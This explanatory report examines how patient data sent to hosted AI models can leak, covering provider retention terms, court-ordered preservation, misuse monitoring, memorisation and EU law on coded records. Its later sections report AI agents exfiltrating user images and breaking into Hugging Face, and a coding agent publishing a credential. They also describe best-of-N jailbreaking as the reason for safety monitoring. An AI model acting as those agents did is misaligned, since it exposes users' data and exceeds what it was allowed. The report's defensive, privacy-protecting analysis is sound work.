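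Zero data retention did not prevent the thefts. At two of the three companies, the stolen requests included some that Dragos had marked for zero retention. An intruder who is already inside the system can copy a prompt while the model is processing it, so deleting the prompt right afterwards doesn't help.

Dragos also tested a marketplace that sends each request to whichever reseller offers the lowest price, and found that a seller could keep the prompts by turning on logging, without breaking into anything. The sellers it traced looked like individuals on home internet connections, and they were trying the planted logins one at a time. A clinic that chose its model by price alone could be sending patient records to a private individual.

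MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, acknowledged that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, stored them in logs and opened some of them automatically, including links from requests marked for zero data retention. It said it had deleted the stored links, turned the system off on the routes it had confirmed, and found no sign of prompts or answers reaching outsiders. Nobody seems to have meant any harm, but patient tables sometimes contain links too, such as a private address for viewing test results, and a monitoring system that opens every link would open those.

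OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints (connections to particular models at particular providers) from its zero-data-retention list, some of them as a precaution. It said that the research had shown no breach of its own systems and that it was adapting Dragos's method to run regular checks. Before the removals, customers who had selected the zero-retention option were relying on a list that included at least some providers that didn't meet its terms.

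One company on OpenRouter's list of incident notices, Together AI, has explained how its prompts leaked. Its *Security event* (2026) concerns requests that customers made in June and July. The company had saved samples of these requests in a private online store for software testing. Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026) recounts that one of the company's AI coding agents then published a credential for the store in a public code repository. An outsider used it to download the samples, which included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. The outsider then tested secrets found in the prompts, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*. Customers learned of this in late November, four months or more after they had sent the requests.

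In February 2025 a hacker called Gloomer used a criminal forum to advertise data from OmniGPT, another service offering many models. CPO Magazine reports Gloomer's claim that the data included 30,000 email addresses and files that users had uploaded. The advertisement shows that someone wanted to profit from the data, but a thief's claims are harder to judge because sellers on such forums have a reason to exaggerate what they have.

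The Dragos test can't detect someone who only reads a patient table. A thief can search millions of stolen prompts for cloud keys and try them all automatically, and each attempt alerts the owner, but no alert is sent when someone reads that Mary Okafor has diabetes. The clinic could adapt the method by adding an invented patient to each sample, with an email address used nowhere else. A message to that address would show that someone had read the row and acted on it. If no message came, the clinic would have learned very little, since a thief looking for cloud keys has no reason to write to a patient.

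## How long providers keep the records: the 2025 court order and the 2026 retention rules

Together AI could leak prompts from June and July only because it had kept copies of them. Once a provider has deleted a prompt, a later intruder can't steal it and the provider can't be made to hand it over to a court.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both publish the terms on which they keep business customers' data. Since 2025, each has kept some data longer than its customers expected, OpenAI because a court ordered it to and Anthropic to monitor for misuse of its most powerful models.

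The terms below apply to the API, the interface through which programs such as data-preparation tools send requests to a model. The ChatGPT website has separate terms.

### What OpenAI keeps by default

OpenAI stores two kinds of data from API requests. The first is abuse-monitoring logs, which help it catch customers who break its rules. These logs can contain the full prompt and answer, plus data derived from them, such as the result of an automatic filter. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

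The other kind is application state, meaning data a feature has to keep to work. If a customer uploads a file to use again next week, OpenAI has to store it until then.

The API has a separate address, called an endpoint, for each type of request, and the amount of application state depends on the endpoint. A text request to Chat Completions, which takes a prompt and returns an answer, normally leaves only the 30-day log and a cache. The cache holds numbers that the model computed from the prompt, so that it needn't repeat the work when another prompt begins the same way. OpenAI encrypts these numbers and keeps them for at most 24 hours.

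The Responses endpoint does a similar job, but by default it also saves the response data for at least 30 days. A tool can prevent this by setting the `store` option to false.

Uploaded files and batch jobs stay on the provider's servers until someone deletes them. In a batch job, the customer submits many requests in one file and collects the answers later, usually at a lower price. Customers can delete files by hand or set an expiry date when they upload them.

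### Cleaning a million rows by batch

Suppose the hospital network with a million patients wants to correct misspelt diagnoses, and its tool sends every row to the model in 50,000 prompts of 20 rows each. Nobody needs the answers immediately, so the tool's maker has good reason to choose the cheaper batch job.

The tool writes the prompts into files, uploads them, and downloads files of corrections. OpenAI then has a million patient records in the uploaded files, the corrected diagnoses in the result files, and the content of both in its abuse-monitoring log. The log entries expire after 30 days, but the files don't. If the hospital cleans the table every week and the tool never deletes anything, OpenAI will have 52 copies of the table after a year.

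A well-made tool deletes the files as soon as it has the results. The cleaning works just as well when a tool leaves them in place, so the hospital may never notice them. If the tool's vendor holds the OpenAI account, the hospital can't look for leftover files itself.

Code generation leaves much less data in the log. If a weekly job sent 200 rows through Chat Completions, the log would hold four or five weeks' worth at any time, or at most 1,000 rows, however long the hospital used it.

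### Who can get zero data retention

Customers have to apply to OpenAI for zero data retention. If approved, they accept additional requirements and take responsibility for ensuring their users follow OpenAI's rules. OpenAI then excludes their content from the abuse-monitoring logs and treats `store` as false, even if a tool sets it to true.

That solves the problem with Responses, but not the one with batch jobs. OpenAI lists files and batches as ineligible for zero data retention, and warns that ineligible endpoints may still store content when it is on. The hospital could therefore have an approved agreement and still have 52 copies of its patient table stored at OpenAI.

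| How the tool sends the table | In the log, up to 30 days | In other storage | With zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every row, in a batch job | 1,000,000 rows | Request and result files, until someone deletes them | The files remain |
| Every row, through Responses with default settings | 1,000,000 rows | Response data, for at least 30 days | Nothing after the cache expires |
| Every row, through Chat Completions | 1,000,000 rows | Nothing after the cache expires | Nothing after the cache expires |
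| 200 rows, through Chat Completions, to generate code | 200 rows | Nothing after the cache expires | Nothing after the cache expires |

Even with zero retention, OpenAI also keeps an image for manual review if its scan of an uploaded image or file suggests child sexual abuse material. After written notice, it can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read content that its filters flag. A customer's own administrators can also accidentally switch zero retention off for a single project.

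Anthropic's zero-retention agreements have similar gaps. Anthropic keeps files uploaded through its Files API until the customer deletes them, and some batch requests can override the agreement. It also stores some cached data for up to 24 hours when a tool requests structured output, meaning an answer in a fixed format. A cleaning tool might well request structured output to get its corrections as a list of rows, columns and new values.

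### The order in New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles. They also say that ChatGPT sometimes repeats those articles almost word for word, which makes its past answers possible evidence. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a US magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to stop deleting those answers.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, including deleted chats. It also covered API content, except from customers using zero-data-retention endpoints. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for schools and universities.

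If the clinic had sent Mary Okafor's row through Chat Completions on 20 May 2025, it would have expected OpenAI to delete the log entry by 19 June. OpenAI would still have had the entry in September, even though neither the clinic nor Mary was involved in the lawsuit. Keeping it wouldn't have broken OpenAI's terms, because the 30-day limit has an exception for legal requirements.

OpenAI argued that the demand was far too broad and broke its privacy commitments to users. But in June, district judge Sidney Stein, who was in charge of the case, told the company to keep preserving the logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025).

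The obligation ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI said in an October update that it was still storing "limited historical" user data from April to September 2025, in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. The April start fits the 30-day log, because on 13 May OpenAI would still have had requests from the middle of April. OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but Australia isn't on that list. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the stored data includes API requests, so the clinic couldn't be sure that Mary's row had been deleted.

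Zero data retention worked well under the 2025 court order, because OpenAI had no prompts to preserve. But the exemption was for customers "using Zero Data Retention endpoints", and the batch endpoint isn't one of them. The hospital's batch files might have fallen under the order despite its zero data retention agreement.

### The 20 million chat logs

On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations 20 million complete ChatGPT logs, with identifying details removed. According to Law360, she reasoned that OpenAI hadn't shown why the existing court orders and its own "exhaustive de-identification" would fail to protect users. Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

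These logs came from ChatGPT, so they presumably did not include a data-preparation tool's API requests, but they could have included a table that someone had pasted into a chat. The privacy of the people in that table would depend on how well OpenAI's process had found their names and whether it had also found their birth dates and postcodes.

Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that by July 2026 the news organisations had asked the court to penalise OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs. A company in this position risks a penalty for deleting too much and angering its customers by keeping too much. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that at the start of November 2026 the parties were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which can settle a case without a trial. OpenAI has given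 no date for deleting the data it saved in 2025.

### Anthropic's rule for its most capable models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of approved partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards. Customers' zero-retention agreements didn't apply to either one.

Anthropic calls these Covered Models, and has since added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the company keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days and then deletes them automatically, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Older Claude models stayed under their existing terms. Among business customers, the rule affected only those that had arranged zero retention, the strictest privacy terms.

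The reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through. Each version on its own looks like a single odd prompt. An OpenAI executive gave another example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A filter that keeps no record of the requests it has checked can't connect the two conversations.

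By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored prompts. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, with each access recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic can also keep flagged content beyond the 30 days. A list of patients with asthma and diabetes seems unlikely to trigger a flag, but a laboratory's table of dangerous pathogens might.

### The same rule through Amazon's cloud

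The rule also applied to customers who used the models through other companies' clouds, such as Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that hosts models from many developers. Some customers had chosen Bedrock because their data stayed with Amazon. InfoQ (2026) asked whether Fable 5 was a one-time exception or "a new normal".

Under the rules AWS published in *Data retention* in June, customers had to choose the `provider_data_share` setting before they could use Fable 5. This setting allowed Amazon to keep their prompts and answers and share them with Anthropic. If a customer had set its account to keep nothing, Bedrock blocked requests to the model and returned an error.

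Three days after the launch, AWS temporarily withdrew both models at Anthropic's request because of a US export-control directive. Customers who had changed their settings to allow data sharing could no longer use Fable 5, but the permission was still in place. InfoQ advised them to restore the old settings.

AWS has since changed the arrangement. In the newer mode, `aws_review`, AWS keeps the data and may review it, but the model's developer doesn't receive it. The old sharing setting no longer causes any sharing. Fable 5.1 requires the new mode, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a repost of AWS's September announcement. Amazon alone now holds a Bedrock customer's prompts, whereas about three months earlier Anthropic held them too.

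### What customers objected to

In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called the rule "a decision we believe will be unpopular" and a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft and other companies restricted their own use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms were unable to adopt them.

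Many of these customers accepted the security argument but had practical objections, which Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes. A business that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all of its own customers and rewrite its contracts. Strict rules also limit who may read some records, such as drug-safety reports and confidential legal advice, so even a trustworthy reviewer at Anthropic might not be allowed to see them.

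### Monitoring without the provider keeping a copy

On 19 August 2026 OpenAI previewed a different solution, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The prompts and answers go into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's automated systems examine related requests together for patterns of misuse. If they find one, OpenAI's staff learn only its category and severity, while the customer gets the full alert. To appeal, the customer can choose to show OpenAI the relevant prompts.

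Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, less than two weeks later. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud account and encrypt it with their own keys. Automated systems check a rolling window of recent traffic, and any warnings go to the customer's security team. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the customer pays its cloud company to store and move the data.

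For the clinic, this would be better than leaving a month of patient rows with the provider. The provider's staff couldn't browse the rows, and a thief who broke into the provider's logs wouldn't find them. A court that wanted them would probably have to ask the clinic, which knows whose they are.

Under either new system, though, a copy of Mary's prompt, including the rows, goes into the clinic's cloud account, and the clinic has to protect it. Under ordinary zero retention, nobody keeps the prompt. If the clinic left that storage open to the public, as 302.ai did, it would expose the patients' data itself. Software also has to read the prompts to check them, so customers rely on the provider to make sure no person does.

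OpenAI has a second version of zero retention for models that it decides can't run with the ordinary one. In this version, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted form. In the August preview, it said that only the customer would have the keys, but its current documentation rules out human review of this content "unless required by applicable law", which suggests that OpenAI could read the content if a court ordered it to.

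### The position in December 2026

Anthropic's 30-day rule is still the default for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, despite Willing's headline that Anthropic is dropping it. Until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is fully available, however, customers that Anthropic or their cloud company considers eligible can use the Fable models with zero data retention. On Amazon's services, this option ends on 31 December 2026, according to the September announcement.

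The temporary option covers a customer's own internal applications, so a hospital that wrote its own cleaning script might qualify. If the hospital bought a data-preparation tool instead, the vendor would need separate terms with Anthropic before it could offer the hospital zero retention.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in late November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that it works on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, and will come to Microsoft's service later. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stays within its systems. The warnings contain no prompts or answers, so a clinic could send them to its ordinary security software without copying patient data there.

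A hospital using Fable through Amazon under the temporary option therefore has a few weeks to set up the new system. If it doesn't, and Amazon doesn't extend the option, it will have to accept retention or go back to an older model. OpenAI now lists Private Safety Processing among its retention options, but customers must first arrange their own storage and meet further technical requirements.

### When a tool changes its model or endpoint

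A small update to a tool can change how long the provider keeps records. Moving from Chat Completions to Responses adds at least 30 days of saved response data unless the tool's maker also changes the `store` setting. Moving to batch jobs to save money leaves files with no expiry date. The cleaned table may look the same after either change, just as nothing visible showed that PandasAI's switch to a new text format had disabled its privacy setting.

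Replacing an older Claude model with Fable 5.2 can have the same effect. On Anthropic's platform, customers divide their work into workspaces, and a workspace with access to a Covered Model can't normally have zero retention. If a colleague turns on retention in a shared workspace to try Fable on marketing copy, the clinic's data-cleaning jobs in that workspace lose zero retention too. The clinic can avoid this by keeping patient data in a separate workspace without access to Covered Models.

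A tool may change models in the middle of a job. When Fable 5 declines a request on safety grounds, the tool can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Under the June rules for Bedrock, AWS applied Opus 4.8's terms to the second attempt, so a single cleaning job could come under two sets of terms.

On Bedrock, an administrator can set the account to keep nothing and add a policy that stops anyone in the organisation from changing that setting. If an update then moves the tool to a model that requires retention, the request fails, and the analyst sees an error instead of unknowingly sending patient data on new terms. AWS warned that setting `store` to false doesn't give the same guarantee, because data sent to some models may still be kept for safety review.

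OpenAI's customers can explicitly set zero retention for the project that handles patient data and have the tool delete its uploaded files after each job. They can also set an expiry date on each upload, so that the files are still deleted if the tool crashes first.

Analysts can also use the earlier test with invented patients to find out which endpoint and model the tool uses. Each saved request has an address, such as one ending in `/v1/responses` or `/v1/batches`, and a request for an answer normally includes the model's name. After an update, analysts can compare both with what the previous version sent. But if the tool sends everything through its vendor's servers, they will see only the vendor's address and will have to ask the vendor which model and endpoint it uses and who deletes the files.

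## Whether records can resurface from a trained model

A provider that stores prompts could train a later model on them. For Mary Okafor's diagnosis to reach a stranger this way, the clinic's tool has to put her row in a prompt, the provider has to add that prompt to its training data, the new model has to memorise the row, and someone else has to get the model to reproduce it. If any of these doesn't happen, her diagnosis can't reach a stranger through the model, although the stored prompt could still leak.

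### Which accounts providers train on

Data-preparation tools usually connect through an API, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't train on paid API traffic by default. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises this for the business versions of ChatGPT and for the API, where the promise dates from March 2023. Anthropic promises the same for its API and for Claude for Work in *How do you use personal data in model training?*. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* says Google won't train on its cloud customers' data without their permission or instruction.

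*Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* explains that on ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, OpenAI can train on chats until the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone". Turning it off protects only new conversations. Google trains on chats and uploaded files while the Keep Activity setting is on, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

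Anthropic lets users of Claude Free, Pro and Max choose whether it can train models on their chats. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, even if users refuse, the company may use chats flagged for safety review to train models for its safety team.

An analyst can send records under unsuitable terms even without using a chatbot. Google has separated paid from unpaid use of its Gemini API since at least May 2024, when its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) took effect. Google uses prompts sent through the unpaid service to develop its products, human reviewers may read them, and in the 2024 terms it tells users not to submit personal information. An analyst who tried PandasAI with a free Gemini key would be sending Google five to ten patients' rows on those terms, and the tool would behave the same way with a paid key.

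Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can write and run a cleaning script. If the analyst signs in to it with a personal Pro account, Anthropic's consumer terms apply, even if the clinic has a business contract. A product's name can also mislead. Under Google's Gemini Enterprise terms from December 2025, Google trained on content from the Starter Edition unless the customer opted out.

Records can also enter training data through feedback buttons. If the analyst clicks thumbs down because Claude misread Mary's birth date, Anthropic may train on the material sent with the feedback, even under business terms. In the consumer Gemini app, feedback can include the last 24 hours of chats and any files in them, even with Keep Activity off.

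OpenAI also lets a business opt in to sharing its API prompts and answers for training, either across the whole organisation or for a single project. If the tool's vendor holds the account, the vendor controls that setting, so the clinic should ask how it is set and whether the contract prohibits the vendor from changing it.

### What GPT-4 remembered of public tables

If Mary's row did enter the training data, the model might be able to reproduce it exactly. OpenAI states that its models don't keep copies of the text they are trained on, but training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute its answers, and these can be enough to reproduce a text word for word. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the first couple of rows of Iris, a well-known table of flower measurements, and it wrote out the whole table.

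Researchers tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both now very old models, on 11 tables. In one test, they gave the model the start of a file and asked it to continue. In another, they gave it several consecutive rows from a random place and asked for the next one. In a third, they removed one distinctive value from a row and asked the model to fill it in. In a fourth, they asked only for the first token of the next row. Many of the values, such as medical measurements, were partly random, so a model that repeatedly got them exactly right had almost certainly seen them before.

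These are GPT-4's results on six of the tables:

| Table | Availability | Next row correct | Missing value correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic* passengers | Public before 2021 | 222 of 250 | 236 of 250 (name) |
| Diabetes study | Public before 2021 | 79 of 250 | 243 of 250 (family-history score) |
| Adult (US incomes) | Public before 2021 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 (survey weight) |
| FICO (credit records) | Download after registration | 2 of 250 | 14 of 250 (age of oldest account) |
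| Spaceship Titanic (invented passengers) | Released in 2022 | 0 of 250 | 2 of 250 (name) |
| Intensive-care patients | Assembled for the study | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 (glucose) |

The diabetes result is the most worrying for a clinic. That table contains real people's blood pressure, glucose and body mass index, though not their names. GPT-4 could fill in a missing value almost every time. The test also resembles a plausible attack on Mary, in which someone who knows her name and birth date asks a model for her diagnosis.

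The Adult table is odd because both models could continue it from the beginning but couldn't complete a single row from the middle. Bordt and colleagues point out that the first rows of popular tables often appear in notebooks, where analysts publish code with its output. Those rows are therefore on the web many more times than the rest. PandasAI also traditionally put a table's first rows in its prompts.

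The few correct answers on the FICO table don't show memorisation, because some of its rows are duplicates that a model can guess. Bordt and colleagues suggest that the registration requirement may have kept the table out of the training data. But a failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a model might have memorised a table that these prompts couldn't draw out.

GPT-4's memory of share prices also ended with its training data. Given the previous 20 days of the NASDAQ index, it predicted the next day's value with a typical error of 0.07% for 2020. For 2022, after its training data ended, the error was 1.30%, slightly worse than repeating the previous day's value.

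Newer models may memorise more. GPT-4 showed somewhat stronger memorisation than GPT-3.5, which fits earlier findings that larger models memorise more. But size alone doesn't determine how much a model memorises. Llama 3.1, an open model with 405 billion parameters, could continue most of the popular tables from the start, but it clearly completed rows from the middle only for Iris.

More recently, in the 2026 film experiment from the first section, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much worse at repairing the films' years once Yang and colleagues hid the titles, so it had been relying heavily on what it learned in training. It may have learned the years from articles about the films rather than by memorising the table. Either way, the information was on many websites.

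### How often one patient's row would appear

Repetition is the main reason to expect a different result for Mary. Earlier research cited by Bordt and colleagues found that models memorise text that appears repeatedly in their training data. OpenAI says that its models are more likely to repeat content that appears often in that data, such as a passage quoted on many websites. Mary's row isn't on any website, and if the clinic sent it once through an account that allowed training, it might appear once among trillions of words.

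A data-preparation tool can send the same row many times, though. Suppose the clinic runs a weekly cleaning job on a free account. If the tool always sends the first five rows, Mary's row goes out 52 times a year in nearly identical prompts. If the tool also resends the earlier conversation with each follow-up question, as datasight does, a weekly session of ten questions would send her row 520 times a year. If a hospital's tool instead drew 100 rows at random each week from a million patients, Mary's row would have about a 0.5% chance of being sent at all during the year.

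It's hard to know whether 52 copies, or even 520, would be enough for the records to resurface. Bordt and colleagues couldn't count the copies behind their results because they didn't know what was in the training data. A provider may also remove duplicates before training. Still, a tool that sends randomly chosen or invented rows avoids building up copies of the same five patients' records.

A stranger would also have to extract the row from the model and recognise it as real. Bordt and colleagues could check each answer against the original table, but a stranger usually couldn't. On the Adult table, GPT-4 produced plausible survey weights but got all 250 wrong. A correct answer isn't proof of a leak either. If a 65-year-old woman called Mary Okafor has type 2 diabetes, a model might guess that simply because the disease is common at her age.

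Providers also try to stop their models from repeating training data. Anthropic trains Claude not to repeat personal data from its training, even when a user asks for it, and OpenAI uses preventive techniques during training and on the model's output. These measures make extraction harder but don't guarantee that it will fail.

### Images that escaped before a model learned them

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions such as visiting websites, had posted ChatGPT users' images on image-hosting sites. The images leaked directly from OpenAI's internal systems, so no model had to memorise them. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the agents had sent data from the company's training and testing systems to outside websites.

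OpenAI counted 53 cases, which could mean 53 images or 53 users with several images each, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026), based on a report from the Belga news agency. The links weren't publicly listed, and OpenAI had removed most of the images by the time it announced the leak. The company did not say whether the images showed real people.

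According to The Brussels Times, the users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. Mills writes that they "had not opted out", which is probably more accurate, since ChatGPT's personal plans allow training by default. Some users may never have seen the setting. OpenAI said it excludes business and API data from training unless an administrator has opted in.

Before training, OpenAI removes account details and uses a filter to remove names, contact details and account numbers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*. Three people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that the resulting data may still contain personal details. For example, if the filter removed a patient's name and phone number from a table but left her birth date, sex and postcode, those could still identify her.

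OpenAI also said it couldn't link the images to user accounts. That protects users from anyone who sees the training data, but it presumably also prevents OpenAI from notifying the people affected, which New South Wales did after the flood-relief upload.

The leak happened before OpenAI added safeguards in response to an earlier incident, in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Those safeguards may prevent a repeat. But any training collection is another copy of users' data, and staff, software or an intruder might expose an image or a patient's row even if it appears there only once.

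### How much weight to give the risk

If the clinic uses a paid business API and nobody has opted in to training, it can give this risk very little weight. For a record to resurface, the provider would have to train on it, by breaking its promise or misconfiguring its systems, and the model would have to memorise a private row that probably appeared only a few times in the training data. Stored logs and intermediaries deserve far more attention, because a thief who reaches them can read Mary's row as it was sent.

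On a consumer account or an unpaid API, the provider may well train on the row. The model is still unlikely to memorise a row that appears once, but the risk is harder to dismiss if a tool sends the same row every week. The larger danger is the copy that the provider keeps for training. If a Claude user allows training, Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them from the account.

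This is reason enough to keep patient rows out of such accounts. If an analyst has already pasted some in, deleting the conversation promptly can help. Anthropic, for example, won't use a deleted chat in future training, but deletion can't remove anything from a model already trained on the chat.

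## Whether coded records are still personal data: the EDPS v SRB judgment

The clinic could reduce most of these risks by removing the names before the tool builds its prompt. It might replace "Mary Okafor" with "P-417" and keep a list of which code belongs to which patient. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), this counts as pseudonymisation if the clinic keeps the list separately and protects it.

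Most duties in the GDPR apply only to personal data, meaning information about "an identified or identifiable natural person". The clinic can identify P-417 by checking its list, but a provider without the list can't, so it was unclear whether sending the coded row disclosed personal data. EU data protection regulators argued that it did, as long as somebody held the list. On 4 September 2025, the EU's highest court rejected that view in EDPS v SRB, a case about a failed bank.

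### The comments sent to Deloitte

The Court of Justice of the EU sets out the facts in its judgment, *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, wrote down or converted investors' holdings in Banco Popular Español and transferred the bank to Banco Santander. It later invited the former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. Participants first proved who they were and what they had owned, then answered seven questions on an online form, which gave each comment a random 33-digit code.

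The SRB received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people, many of them duplicates. In June 2019 it gave 1,104 of the comments to Deloitte, the consulting firm that had valued the bank. Deloitte also received each comment's code, but only the SRB could use the code to find the author. Even the SRB staff who read the comments couldn't see the identity documents. The SRB kept the codes so that it could prove in court that it had considered every comment.

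Some participants complained that the SRB's privacy statement hadn't mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed. The SRB replied that it had given Deloitte no personal data. In 2023 a lower EU court annulled the EDPS's decision, and the EDPS appealed.

The case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Court held that the regulation's definition of personal data must be read the same way as the GDPR's.

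### What the Court decided

The Court refused to treat coded data as personal "in all cases and for every person". The comments were personal data for the SRB, which could trace who wrote them. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, as long as it couldn't undo the coding or identify the writers by other means, such as comparing the comments with other information.

The Court considers only the methods that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, given the cost, the time and the available technology. It disregards the risk of identification if that risk is insignificant because the law prohibits identification or because it would take disproportionate effort.

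Data can also become personal again when a recipient passes them on. If Deloitte had given the comments to a company that could identify the people who wrote them, the comments would have been personal data in that transfer and in anything the company then did with them.

The SRB still lost on its duty to inform people. When an organisation collects personal data, it has to tell people who will receive it, or at least what kind of recipient will. The SRB could identify everyone then, so it made no difference whether Deloitte could do so later. The Court reasoned that people need this information to decide whether to hand over their data. If the clinic already plans to use a hosted model when Mary registers, it should therefore tell her, even if it intends to code every row. The judgment doesn't cover a clinic that adopts such a tool years after she registered, but updating the privacy notice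 and telling existing patients would be safer.

The judgment also matters for free text, because the Court held that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to the person who expresses it. It cited an earlier case in which an examiner's comments on an exam script were information about both the candidate and the examiner. By that reasoning, a doctor's note that "Mary seems unsure of her dose" is personal data about both Mary and the doctor. A tool that replaced only patients' names would leave the doctors' names in the prompt.

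### What the Court left open

The Court did not decide whether Deloitte could identify anyone, because the complaint depended on what the SRB knew. It sent the SRB's remaining argument, about its right to good administration, back to the General Court. LaCasse reports in *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court* that the parties withdrew the case in December 2025, before that court could rule. An EDPS official told LaCasse that the office regards the Court of Justice's judgment as "fully valid and binding".

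When the recipient can't identify anyone, the Court also didn't say whether the sender needs a data-processing contract or must follow the rules on transfers abroad, which are the duties a clinic would most like to avoid by coding its rows.

### The clinic's table under codes

The GDPR wouldn't normally apply to a Melbourne clinic treating local patients, so suppose the clinic is in Belgium. It replaces the names and phone numbers with codes and leaves everything else alone. Mary's row becomes:

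```
P-417;03/04/1961;F;3056;T-882;type 2 diabets;71.0
```

Whether this is personal data depends on who holds it:

| Holder | What it could use to identify Mary | Personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic | The list of codes and the original table | Yes |
| A tool vendor that does the coding on its own servers | The original row | Yes |
| A gateway that receives the coded row | Her birth date, sex and postcode, with another list of names | Probably |
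| The provider | The same, plus any earlier prompts it has kept | Probably |

If the clinic uploads its table to a vendor's web service that replaces the names and then calls the model, the vendor still receives the names. To keep the names from the vendor, the clinic has to code the records on its own computers.

The coded records are probably still personal data for the provider, because researchers have identified people from a birth date, sex and postcode, as the next section describes. The provider may also have more data to compare them with than the clinic realises. If the clinic sent the same table last month with names instead of codes, the provider's logs could connect P-417 to Mary, as could an error message containing her real name.

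The provider would have a stronger case if its staff had no reason to identify a Belgian patient and its contract forbade them to try, especially if it also deleted the prompt immediately. But the Court referred to identification that the law prohibits and didn't say whether a contractual ban would be enough.

The clinic would have a stronger case if it also removed the postcode and reduced the birth date to a year. The provider would then know only that a woman born in 1961 has type 2 diabetes and weighs 71 kg. Without another source of information about her, it would be unlikely to be able to identify her, so the row would probably not be personal data for the provider.

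### Controllers, processors and their contracts

Since the coded row remains personal data for the clinic, the cautious approach is to use the same contracts as for a row with names.

Responsibility under the GDPR depends on whether an organisation is a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, or a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Here the clinic is the controller, and the tool's vendor and the provider are normally processors. But a provider that uses the rows for its own purposes, such as training its next model, becomes a controller for that use. It then needs its own legal ground and, for health data, must also meet one of the GDPR's limited exceptions. Monitoring prompts for abuse is harder to classify, because the provider does it partly for its own protection.

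Article 28 of the GDPR requires a binding contract between controller and processor. It has to describe the data, the people concerned, and the purpose and length of the work. It must also commit the processor to:

- follow the controller's documented instructions, including on transfers abroad
- keep the data secure and bind its staff to confidentiality
- use subcontractors only with the controller's authorisation, and on the same terms
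- help the controller with people's requests, data breaches and risk assessments
- delete or return the data when the service ends
- provide evidence that it complies, and allow audits.

If the clinic's vendor sends prompts through a gateway to a provider, the clinic needs a contract with the vendor, and the vendor has to pass the same duties down the chain. If the gateway fails to meet them, the vendor remains liable to the clinic. The clinic can give general permission for subcontractors, but the vendor must then tell the clinic about any change and give it a chance to object. A marketplace that picks the cheapest seller for each request, like the one Dragos tested, could hardly do that.

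Even with a contract, the clinic should send only the columns the job needs, because the GDPR limits personal data to what the purpose requires.

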